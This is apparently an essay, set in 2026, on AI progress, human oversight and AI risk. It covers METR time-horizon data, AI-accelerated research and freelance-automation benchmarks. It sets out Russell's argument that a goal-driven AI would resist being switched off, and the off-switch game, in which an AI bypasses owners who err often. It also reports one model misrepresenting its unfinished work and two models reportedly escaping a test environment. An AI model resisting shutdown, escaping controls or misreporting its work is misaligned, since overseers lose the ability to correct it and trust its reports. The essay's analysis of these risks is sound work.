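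The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. Kinniment and colleagues put the current pace at one doubling every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate, which was based on models going back to 2019.

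A model with a time horizon of 27 hours fails half the tasks of that length, and the tasks are mostly in software, so the figure does not mean that it can do any job for three or four days without help. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

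Results from inside AI companies point to a bigger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR-style projections with data from OpenAI and Google on research tasks that their own employees gave to AI. The measure is the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. A projection for September 2026 gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes).

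These figures sound worse than they are, because 80 per cent is a demanding standard. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on a computer independently) completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take two to four hours. Both results can be true if success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so that a model often completes a long task but can also fail a short one. Naam also discusses the objections that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead. Even allowing for these objections, his comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's figures as a measure of how long a model can work unsupervised in an ordinary office.

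### AI that helps to build AI

Butler's condition, that machines learn to make machines, no longer looks remote for software. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is weaker evidence than an outside measurement. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

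Using Anthropic's internal data, METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

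Outsiders can check little of this. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If the estimate is right, Good's feedback loop has started, but it won't necessarily run away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into steps: better models do more research work, this adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort produces still better models. He found strong new evidence that better models do more research, and some evidence that extra effort improves models more than he had thought.

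Davidson worries most about the step from more research labour to more total research effort, because AI researchers also need expensive chips to test their ideas. If a company has ten times as much research labour but the same number of chips, most of its new ideas may have to wait to be tested. He thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the view that this shortage would slow progress immediately, but it could still do so later. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but still far from inevitable.

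Much of Butler's condition remains unmet. AI can write much of the code for its successor, but people still build and run the chip factories and power stations, and strong AI without capable robots would continue to need those people.

### Learning the new jobs

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Remote Labor Index* that moving to other work may not help displaced workers this time. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do the other jobs they trained for. A machine that could do all of today's remote work would probably have the same general skills that let people learn new jobs, so it could learn those jobs too. New tasks might then no longer restore the demand for labour that automation had taken away.

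The argument depends on a machine that can do all of today's remote work, and no such machine exists yet. To measure how close AI is, Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for pay, from architecture and animation to data analysis. A typical project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents got the same brief and files, and three people compared each result with the freelancer's. A project counted as automated only if most of them thought a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and that it met the brief at least as well as the freelancer's.

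In 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or six out of 240. Some failures were crude, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise came from a better setup, including professional software and a second agent that criticised each draft.

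Most of the work still fell short of a professional standard, and one model presented a generated picture of a bathroom as a view of the 3D model it was supposed to have built. An automated judge would have missed much of this, since it put the success rates of two new models between two and three times as high as human judges did.

The Center for AI Safety also found that these projects do not fit METR's way of measuring progress. Models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly. A single time horizon can't describe abilities this uneven.

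Even a perfect score would not prove the premise about new jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas people in most professions also have to work out what needs doing. A direct test would be to give a machine a job that did not exist when its makers trained it, and compare how quickly it and a person learn the work.

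### What may be missing

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the whole projection is wrong. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (written in September 2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. If one is possible, he believes it will require many key innovations that are still missing, and that making large language models (the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT) bigger will not be nearly enough. He calls the idea that the models will find these innovations themselves a "trope" that futurists have repeated since the 1960s, and links to Good's paper.

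Good's idea could be right despite its age, and his followers can now cite some measurements. Newport also doesn't name the missing innovations, which makes it hard to tell whether a new model has supplied one. But he has identified the weak point in the argument, which is that speeding up research by writing code and running experiments is different from having the ideas. If progress needs several new ideas, the speed-up may not be enough for AI to surpass people.

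METR's request that models design new tests of AI was a small trial of this, because designing a useful test takes an idea as well as code. METR's staff could not use any of the designs.

People who expect machines to surpass us can reply that models are getting better at such work. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models can also speed up research by doing the routine parts. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs, though they failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Both points are fair, but an intelligence explosion without people would also require machines to have useful ideas of their own. For now, METR's result is stronger evidence for Newport's view than anything in his essay.

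Unreliable work is another reason for doubt. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues found that 36 per cent of the freelance projects that AI agents handed in were incomplete and 18 per cent contained corrupted files. Even rare errors add up in long jobs. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, it will complete the job without a mistake only about 54 per cent of the time.

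Those failures came from the models of 2025, and Fable 5 has since done much better on the same projects. A model can also catch some of its own mistakes if it can check each step, as Lean allows for proofs. Such checks help less with a floor plan or an advertisement, which the model has to judge by looking at it, and Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures on freelance projects came from trouble doing this. Machines could still surpass people in some kinds of thinking despite this weakness, but it counts against the claim that they are about to do so in all of them.

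### Forecasts that were too fast and too slow

The early enthusiasts expected far too much. In 1965 Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer who mocked fears of automation a year later, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they still could not reliably recognise a face or hold a conversation. Good thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His paper suggests one reason for the mistake. He believed its designers would first have to understand more about the brain or human thought, and he had no good way of knowing how long that would take. Modern AI has advanced mostly by training larger systems on more data, before researchers gained that understanding.

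Several recent forecasters have made the opposite mistake of underestimating how much AI progress would accelerate, and METR's report on Anthropic surprised many of them. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, whereas METR's estimate implies 1.7 times. Even Lifland and colleagues, who expect very fast progress, called the acceleration very unexpected. Davidson wrote that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised.

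Forecasts of time horizons have gone wrong in the same way. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* noted that the doubling time had shortened, but predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027. By November it had become faster still. Later in 2026, a METR researcher admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* to having been too cautious, and guessed that models would have a time horizon of more than 100 hours on the kind of software tasks METR uses by the end of the year. That guess may prove too high, since public models were at 27 hours in late November, although METR's newer tasks are harder.

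Simon and Good predicted when machines would match or surpass people in general, while the recent forecasts mostly looked about a year ahead at measurable things, such as the speed of research or the length of a task. The recent forecasts are a handful of examples, not a systematic record. Their errors are some evidence that AI has been improving faster than specialists expected, but weaker evidence about how far it still has to go. In July 2026 the best model tested could still satisfy the client on only about one freelance project in six.

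Forecasters disagree even about how far AI has already advanced. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. Naam finds that AI at OpenAI and Google is far behind the scenario's timeline, while Lifland and colleagues, who work on the project, find that Anthropic is five months ahead of it. Naam measures the length of real tasks that models complete reliably, and Lifland and colleagues look at how much AI is speeding up research. Both could be right if unreliable models can greatly speed up research, since researchers can discard the failures and keep what works.

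Lifland and colleagues now expect that by some point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Before METR's report, even the one who expected this soonest gave it only an even chance of happening before 2029. Simon's forecast took twenty years to fail, but it should be possible to judge this one within about a year.

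## The view that people will stay needed to set goals and oversee

Even if machines become better than people at every kind of thinking, people may still have to tell them what to do and check the results. Those who take this view expect human work to shift from doing tasks to directing the machines that do them.

People who hold this view have several independent reasons, some about who will be in charge and others mainly about who will have a job. Machines may have no aims of their own, and people may be unable to spell out in advance what they want. Somebody has to answer for mistakes. Customers sometimes want a person. Institutions change slowly, and they can refuse to hand over control.

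### Machines with no aims of their own

Ada Lovelace gave the oldest version of the argument in her 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. *Ada Lovelace* (2012), a notebook, reprints the passage in which she warned against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers and wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She saw its job as helping people use what they already knew. But she expected it to influence science indirectly, because mathematicians would see their subject in a new light as they rearranged it to suit the machine. Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* quotes this part of the note, which people who cite her objection often leave out.

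Machine learning has largely refuted Lovelace's objection that machines cannot originate methods, since Claude contributed steps to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had told it to take. Her objection still has force for aims, because the goal of proving the hypothesis came from a mathematician.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor gives a reason to think people will stay needed to set goals. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she argues that today's AI systems are not conscious, cannot feel pain, joy, fear or love, and have no sense of their place in the world. They answer "the questions we choose to ask". If nothing matters to a machine, it has no reason of its own to prefer one outcome to another, so people have to decide which outcome to aim for.

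However, a machine doesn't need feelings to pursue a goal. A thermostat has none, and it still keeps a room at 20 degrees. People could give a capable machine a broad goal once, such as making a company profitable, and leave it to work out everything else. So even if the goals of machines start with people, as Vallor's point suggests, people may not stay in control of how machines carry them out.

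### Wiener against Samuel

Two pioneers of computing argued about this in the journal *Science* in 1960. Norbert Wiener had warned ten years earlier that automatic machines would destroy jobs. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) turned to the control of machines and rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. As evidence, he cited checkers (draughts) programs that used the record of past games to adjust how much weight they gave each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it.

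Wiener worried more about machines' speed than their cleverness. If a machine acts faster than people can understand what it is doing, they may realise too late that they should have stopped it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before realising that production should have stopped six months earlier. He wrote that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt should first make sure its purpose is the one "which we really desire". He also doubted that anyone could build an assistant that was both perfectly obedient and perfectly intelligent, and compared the problem to that of a Roman master with a clever Greek slave.

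Arthur Samuel was well placed to reply, because he had written a checkers program of this kind. History of Information's *Arthur Samuel Proves that Machines Can Learn from Past Errors* dates his published results to July 1959. He answered Wiener in Science in September 1960, in a piece excerpted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. A machine "is not a genie", Samuel wrote, and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or smaller ones it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. On this view, a program that beats its author at checkers is still carrying out his intentions, because he told it to win and how to learn.

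Samuel and Wiener were partly answering different questions. Samuel was explaining where a machine's goals come from, while Wiener was asking whether people would like the result. For example, the owner of the bottle plant could set all of its goals and still go bankrupt.

Modern learning systems have weakened Samuel's claim that a machine follows rules its programmer specified, because nobody writes the rules that a trained model learns. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, mention AlphaProof, an AI system whose solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad were correct but contained redundant or inexplicable steps. People had chosen the problems and decided what counted as success, as Samuel said they would, but they had not chosen the steps AlphaProof used to solve them.

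Wiener's warning applies less to AlphaProof, because mathematicians can check a strange proof for as long as they like before they rely on it. The danger he described arises when a machine's actions take effect before anyone has checked them.

Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later view an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and judged that events had shown the fears to be largely unjustified. But few of the computers in use by 1981 learned anything, so their record was a poor test of Wiener's warning about machines that learn. Samuel also complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings. Wiener might have accepted part of this, since he also traced the danger to people, but unlike Samuel he did not find that reassuring. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than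 Men?*, he said that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness" about what people can safely leave to machines.

### Wishes that nobody can write out in full

A second reason for keeping people involved is that their instructions may leave out some of what they want. The owner of the bottle factory wanted bottles that he could sell, but his instruction didn't mention selling them. If he added a rule about sales, he would then need others about price, breakages and pollution, and he might discover some of them only after seeing a result he disliked. Wiener retells W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

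Even mathematicians leave some assumptions unstated. Fermat's last theorem states that if *n* is a whole number greater than 2, no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. The theorem assumes that the natural numbers start at 1. Klowden and Tao point out that if a machine lets them start at 0, it can prove the theorem false with a counterexample such as 0<sup>3</sup> + 1<sup>3</sup> = 1<sup>3</sup>, and a proof checker will certify the proof. Somebody who knew what mathematicians meant would still have to notice that the machine had disproved a different statement.

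A machine could learn this convention, as students do. The more it knows about how people usually speak and what they usually want, the more gaps it can fill by itself. The argument is strongest in new situations, or where people disagree about what they want, because there is no settled practice to learn.

### Judgement and prediction

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb made this division of labour more precise, notably in their book *Prediction Machines* (2018). They treat AI as a cheap source of predictions. A decision also requires judgement, by which they mean deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.

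Suppose a machine predicts the chance of rain, and a person uses the prediction to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The person rates the nuisance of carrying it at 2 and the harm of getting wet at 10. If the chance of rain is *p*, the expected harm of leaving the umbrella at home is 10*p*, so carrying it is better when *p* is above 20 per cent. Somebody in old clothes might rate getting wet at only 4, which raises the threshold to 2/4, or 50 per cent. If the machine predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain, the first person should take an umbrella and the second should not, because they rate getting wet differently.

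Agrawal and his co-authors argue that judgement becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. If it rains on 30 per cent of days and there is no forecast, someone in good clothes carries an umbrella every day, an inconvenience they rate at 2. With a perfect forecast, they carry it only on rainy days, and the average inconvenience falls to 0.6. The forecast helps them only because they have judged that carrying an umbrella is better than getting wet.

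The same example shows that better prediction can also reduce the need for judgement. With a perfect forecast, the person in old clothes and the other person both take an umbrella only when it is going to rain. It no longer matters whether getting wet counts as a loss of 4 or 10, as long as the loss is more than 2. Harder decisions require judgement even when prediction is perfect. A surgeon who knew exactly how each operation would turn out would still need to know whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a less painful one.

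A more serious objection is that a machine can learn the costs from past choices. If somebody takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 25 per cent or more, and leaves it at home when it is 15 per cent or less, getting wet must cost them between 2/0.25 = 8 and 2/0.15 ≈ 13.3. A few more choices would narrow the range, and the machine could then decide without asking.

Defenders of human judgement can reply that choices reveal how much people mind an outcome only when they choose deliberately and their circumstances stay the same. A person who forgot their umbrella looks like one who doesn't mind the rain. On the morning of a wedding, someone might mind getting wet far more than their earlier choices would suggest. Past choices are an even worse guide when they affect other people. A bank's old decisions about loans show what the bank valued, which may not be what it ought to value.

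This reply is sound, but it concedes that people would make far fewer decisions. The machine can refer uncertain cases to people, and each answer leaves it with fewer to refer later. People would still make the new and disputed decisions, which may be the most important ones.

Much of what professionals call judgement may also turn out to be prediction. The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, recalls that economists used to think medical diagnosis was safe from automation because doctors relied on judgement that they could not put into rules. Many systems now diagnose problems as accurately as doctors do, without copying their judgement. Many of them instead compare a photograph of the patient's ailment with thousands of others. In the economists' terms, diagnosis was always a prediction, and the judgement lies in deciding what to do about the diagnosis.

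### Someone to answer for the result

People may also want a human in charge for moral reasons. Susskind discusses judges passing sentence, soldiers firing weapons and doctors making life-or-death decisions. Some philosophers hold that only people can make a genuine moral judgement, or that only people can bear responsibility. Others think a person who judges another has a solidarity with them that a machine could not share.

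None of these reasons depends on machines being bad at the job, so better machines would not remove them. A defendant might accept that a machine hands out fairer sentences on average and still object to being sentenced by one.

Susskind thinks reasons for wanting a human to decide will last only if they don't depend on results. For example, some people want a human judge because a human can explain the decision, but machines may eventually explain their decisions better than people do. Doctors who have to justify a diagnosis often end up appealing to intuition. Someone who thinks a person should decide regardless of the results can reject this argument, but may find that harder as the machine's results improve, particularly if insisting on a human doctor means that more patients die.

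The law could also hold somebody responsible without requiring a person to take part in every decision. When a lift fails, a court can hold its owner or manufacturer liable, even though nobody was operating it. A company could be liable for its AI in the same way and buy insurance against the AI's mistakes. This would settle who pays, but it might not satisfy a victim who wants a person to have thought about their case.

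Where the rules do require a person, that person has to do more than sign to provide oversight. For example, a radiologist who signs a thousand reports without looking at the scans would take the blame for any errors without having checked for them.

### Where people want people

Chess shows that people can keep their place after machines have beaten them. The world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997 and later placed his hopes in "centaur" chess, in which a person and a machine play as a team. Susskind argues that Kasparov was wrong twice. Centaur chess had no future, because machines became so strong that it is no longer clear that a human partner adds anything. Ordinary chess between people survived, and by 2022 it was more popular than it had been since the 1972 world championship, because the audience wanted to watch human beings push their limits.

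Susskind sees the same preference in people who buy hand-made furniture or admire a painting partly because somebody painted it. He also distinguishes two kinds of empathy, recognising what a person feels and feeling something in return. Machines are increasingly good at the first but do not have the second, which a dying patient may want.

He warns against overstating this. Automated checkouts have replaced friendly cashiers, and tax software has replaced visits to the accountant, because customers mostly wanted to pay for their shopping and file their returns, even though professionals often say that clients value the personal touch. Few people would insist on a human doctor if a machine were much better. Tastes can also change, and some people may come to prefer music made by an AI.

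A preference for people over machines protects jobs but does little to keep people in control, since neither a chess player nor a nurse sets a machine's goals. The demand for human company could support many more workers than the demand for human champions, because a nurse can sit with only one patient at a time, while millions of people can watch the same two grandmasters.

### AI as a normal technology

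The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument less on what machines lack than on how societies adopt them. They made it in the 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology and have since developed it in a newsletter of the same name. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world as electricity and other powerful technologies did, with people deciding how to use it at each step. They expect much of human work to become directing and controlling AI.

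In their account, AI affects society in four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn the models into products, early users learn to work with the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan reviewed the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, and said that the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun. When factory owners first bought electric generators, they put them where the steam engines had been and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line. The telephone industry was even slower to change. Automatic switching existed by the 1890s, but the American company AT&T used some manual switchboards until around 1980.

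Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing the program and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. AI is speeding up the building, but he estimates building was only about a third of the job. Even if it took no time, an engineer whose other duties stayed the same would get only 1.5 times as much done. He compares the engineers of the future to crane operators, who control where the load goes while the machine does the lifting.

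He also thinks AI is still too unreliable to do most important work without supervision. An agent that completes 70 per cent of its tasks might always succeed at the same ones, so that an employer can give it only those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30 per cent of the time, so that somebody has to check everything. Standard tests give both agents the same score. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy. In the keynote, Narayanan reported that the accuracy of leading models had risen dramatically over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

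Narayanan and Kapoor believe people can keep control of AI by limiting from the outside what it is able to do, whether or not it shares human values. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". Narayanan said that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI behaved well, and that governments should prevent it.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes most of this, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that outside controls are enough. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow effects would not prove AI is a normal technology, because an unprecedented one could also start gradually. That objection is logically right, and it matters most for control, because a delay of decades gives people time to prepare but does not guarantee that they will still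 be in charge afterwards.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* also questions whether human control would mean much. It discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives who consult AI on most or all of their big decisions. Such an executive could overrule the AI but might never have a good reason to, so the AI would in effect run the company even though a human headed it.

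Narayanan sees a similar danger in his own work. He warned his audience against handing a task to an agent and accepting whatever comes back, and against using AI for things they have not mastered, because they would lose what little skill they had. He spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and ways of working with AI. This is good advice for a professor, but it puts a firm at a disadvantage if its rivals don't follow it. Klowden and Tao make the same point about research, where a careful user of AI may fall behind less scrupulous competitors. If staying in control is a choice, as Narayanan says, competition will make it harder to choose.

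### Mathematicians change their role

Mathematics is further along this path than most professions. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, and Tanya Klowden, who studies art, describe how experts used to judge a long proof partly by its "smell". A good proof read as a story about why the result was true, and a bad one usually looked suspicious before anybody had found the error. AI has made this test unreliable because it can write a polished argument that rests on an absurd mistake, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime, or a correct proof from which the reader learns nothing.

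Proof checkers like Lean can take over line-by-line verification. Klowden and Tao expect mathematicians to spend more time choosing problems, making sure that the formal statement means what they intended, explaining why a result holds and deciding whether it matters. These tasks are harder to automate because they are difficult to score and published papers rarely record the false starts that led to a proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case of this division of work. Nobody will read all of its code, but a mathematician can read the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

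Klowden and Tao recommend using AI to create new work only where people or proof checkers can verify it. They admit that this rule would become obsolete if machines matched experts in every practical way. For that future, they suggest a change in outlook like the Copernican revolution. People accepted that the Earth is not the centre of the universe and kept caring about it more than about other planets. Similarly, people could accept that human intelligence is one kind among several and still pursue the questions that interest them.

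The wish to understand is a different reason for keeping people involved. Mathematicians would carry on for that reason even if a machine could find the answer sooner. Narayanan takes a similar view of science, and expects new jobs for people who extract human understanding from AI's solutions. This is a good reason to go on doing mathematics, but it leaves open who would pay for it, as did Turing's reassurance to intellectuals in 1951.

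### Some people or many people

In his keynote, Narayanan compared the change in work to the move from rowing boats to ships with engines. He said that when engines took over the rowing, the human jobs did not disappear but became more specialised and shifted to deciding where the ship should go. The comparison is less comforting about the number of jobs, since an ancient Greek warship had about 170 rowers and a modern container ship crosses the ocean with 20 to 30 people aboard.

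He answers that cheaper work creates more demand. He says that several waves of new tools each made software engineers nearly ten times as productive, and that their number still grew roughly 10,000-fold because the world wanted so much more software. As with the radiologists, though, the jobs survive only if demand grows enough. If one person with AI can do what used to take 100, people have to buy 100 times as much of the work to keep all 100 employed. They might want that much more software, but they are unlikely to want 100 times as many tax returns.

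The kind of work that remains also affects how many people can do it. Autor and Thompson argue that when machines take over a job's simpler tasks, the rest of the job demands more expertise. Wages rise for workers who have that expertise, and less expert workers have to leave. When machines take over the hardest tasks instead, more people can do the job, but it tends to pay less. Setting goals for very capable machines and checking their work would be expert work in most fields, which suggests well-paid jobs for a few people.

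Susskind reaches a similar conclusion about the economy as a whole. Even if machines are better at everything, it may still be efficient to leave people the tasks at which their disadvantage is smallest, but he finds no economic law that guarantees enough of this work for everyone to earn a decent living. The need for human direction does not guarantee enough work either. A company could have one director who sets its goals, reviews its results and answers for it in court, while machines do all the work its thousands of employees used to do.

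## The case for fearing strong AI

If one director with machines can do the work of thousands of employees, people have more to fear than losing their jobs. The machines might stop obeying the director. They might all obey their owners while governments and firms lose their reasons to look after people who no longer work. Or they might obey so reliably that a few directors could do as they pleased with everybody else. Many writers hold more than one of these fears, but the fears rest on different premises, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

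### Machines that people cannot correct

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell traces the danger to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, people cannot write an objective that includes everything they care about. A superhuman machine could do enormous damage by pursuing the objective it was given.

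Learning makes this harder, because engineers do not write a modern model's goals. They reward behaviour they like, and the model ends up with whatever tendencies produced that behaviour. In an experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, a program learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the far right. The researchers could not have worked out from its training scores whether it had learned to get the coin or to go right, because both earned the same rewards.

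Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare training to evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food, and so gave humans a taste for sweetness. People now make sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with aims just as loosely related to what its makers rewarded.

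The next premise is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself. Russell's machine has no wish to live, but it cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off. Money, computing power and access to other systems also help with most goals, whether curing a disease or calculating digits of pi. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has said, much like the Law & Liberty essay, that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell's argument doesn't depend on such an instinct, only on the machine needing to stay on to finish its task.

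The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a different objection, that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell accepts that it might, but argues that it would not stop for that reason unless its goal included avoiding such trouble. He points out that becoming a better driver doesn't make a self-driving car start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17.

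A machine that can outthink its operators would foresee their attempt to switch it off and prevent it. Russell compares relying on the off switch to planning to beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares, which is correct but requires outplaying AlphaGo.

The argument is weakest where it moves from having a goal to pursuing it without limit. A model that has to summarise a document by five o'clock gains almost nothing from seizing a power station. Today's models also learn from human writing and feedback, so they pick up many of the limits that people observe, and they do not obviously maximise anything.

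Companies are training models for longer and more open-ended jobs because those are worth more. A machine that has to run a business for ten years has far more use for money, allies and freedom from interference than one that writes summaries. A model may not need to be superintelligent to get around a restriction. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mentions two OpenAI models that reportedly escaped from a closed test environment.

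### A machine that leaves the switch alone

Russell thinks the risks are "neither minimal nor insuperable". His remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want. He and three colleagues worked out the reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner can tell good plans from bad ones, the owner will block a bad plan, and the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine that shares its owner's goals therefore does best by letting the owner decide whether to switch it off.

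The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability *e*, letting them decide is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. A machine whose owner is wrong half the time therefore has a reason to bypass them, and people are most likely to be wrong about plans too complicated for them to follow. A machine that is already certain its plan is good also gains nothing by asking. Nobody has yet shown how to give a large language model the right kind of uncertainty and maintain it as the model becomes more capable.

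Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes another solution. He wants developers to build what he calls "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. Such a machine would have less reason to resist correction. It would also be less useful to customers who want AI to carry out tasks, so a company that built only this kind would give up much of the market for agents.

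Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, because they believe it would almost certainly kill everyone. They disagree with more hopeful researchers largely about how many attempts people will get. AI companies expect to find faults in weaker models and fix them before building stronger ones, much as engineers learned from early aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method might work on every machine people can overpower and then fail on the first one they can't, after which nobody could try again.

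Their reply doesn't show that such a failure is nearly certain, since lessons from weaker machines may carry over. But the hopeful view relies on unfinished work. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the effort to make AI pursue the aims its makers intend. In a post quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

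### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose their influence even if every machine did what its owner asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without them. People have mostly been making things for other people. Labour has earned about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending.

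Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need protects people more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If machines do the work, governments will need people less.

Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxing people's work and is considering a cut to education that would lower earnings by a tenth. The cut would cost it 8 per cent of its revenue. If machines produced nearly everything, and only 5 per cent of revenue came from taxing people's work, the same cut would cost it 0.5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues find a partial precedent in rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources. Such states depend less on their citizens and can keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing the money with them.

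Competition could produce this outcome even if no government or firm wants it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't, and a country with human planners may fall behind one that hands planning to machines. The firms that gain can then use their profits to shift the law and public opinion in their favour. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In the harsher one, machine-run industries outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is growing fast.

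Sharing out the profits would deal with lost income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would leave people relying for their living on a state that no longer needed them.

The natural objection is that rich democracies already look after millions of people whose labour they don't need. Most pensioners will never work again, and politicians court them because they vote. Norway has earned large sums from oil since the 1970s and remains one of the world's most democratic countries.

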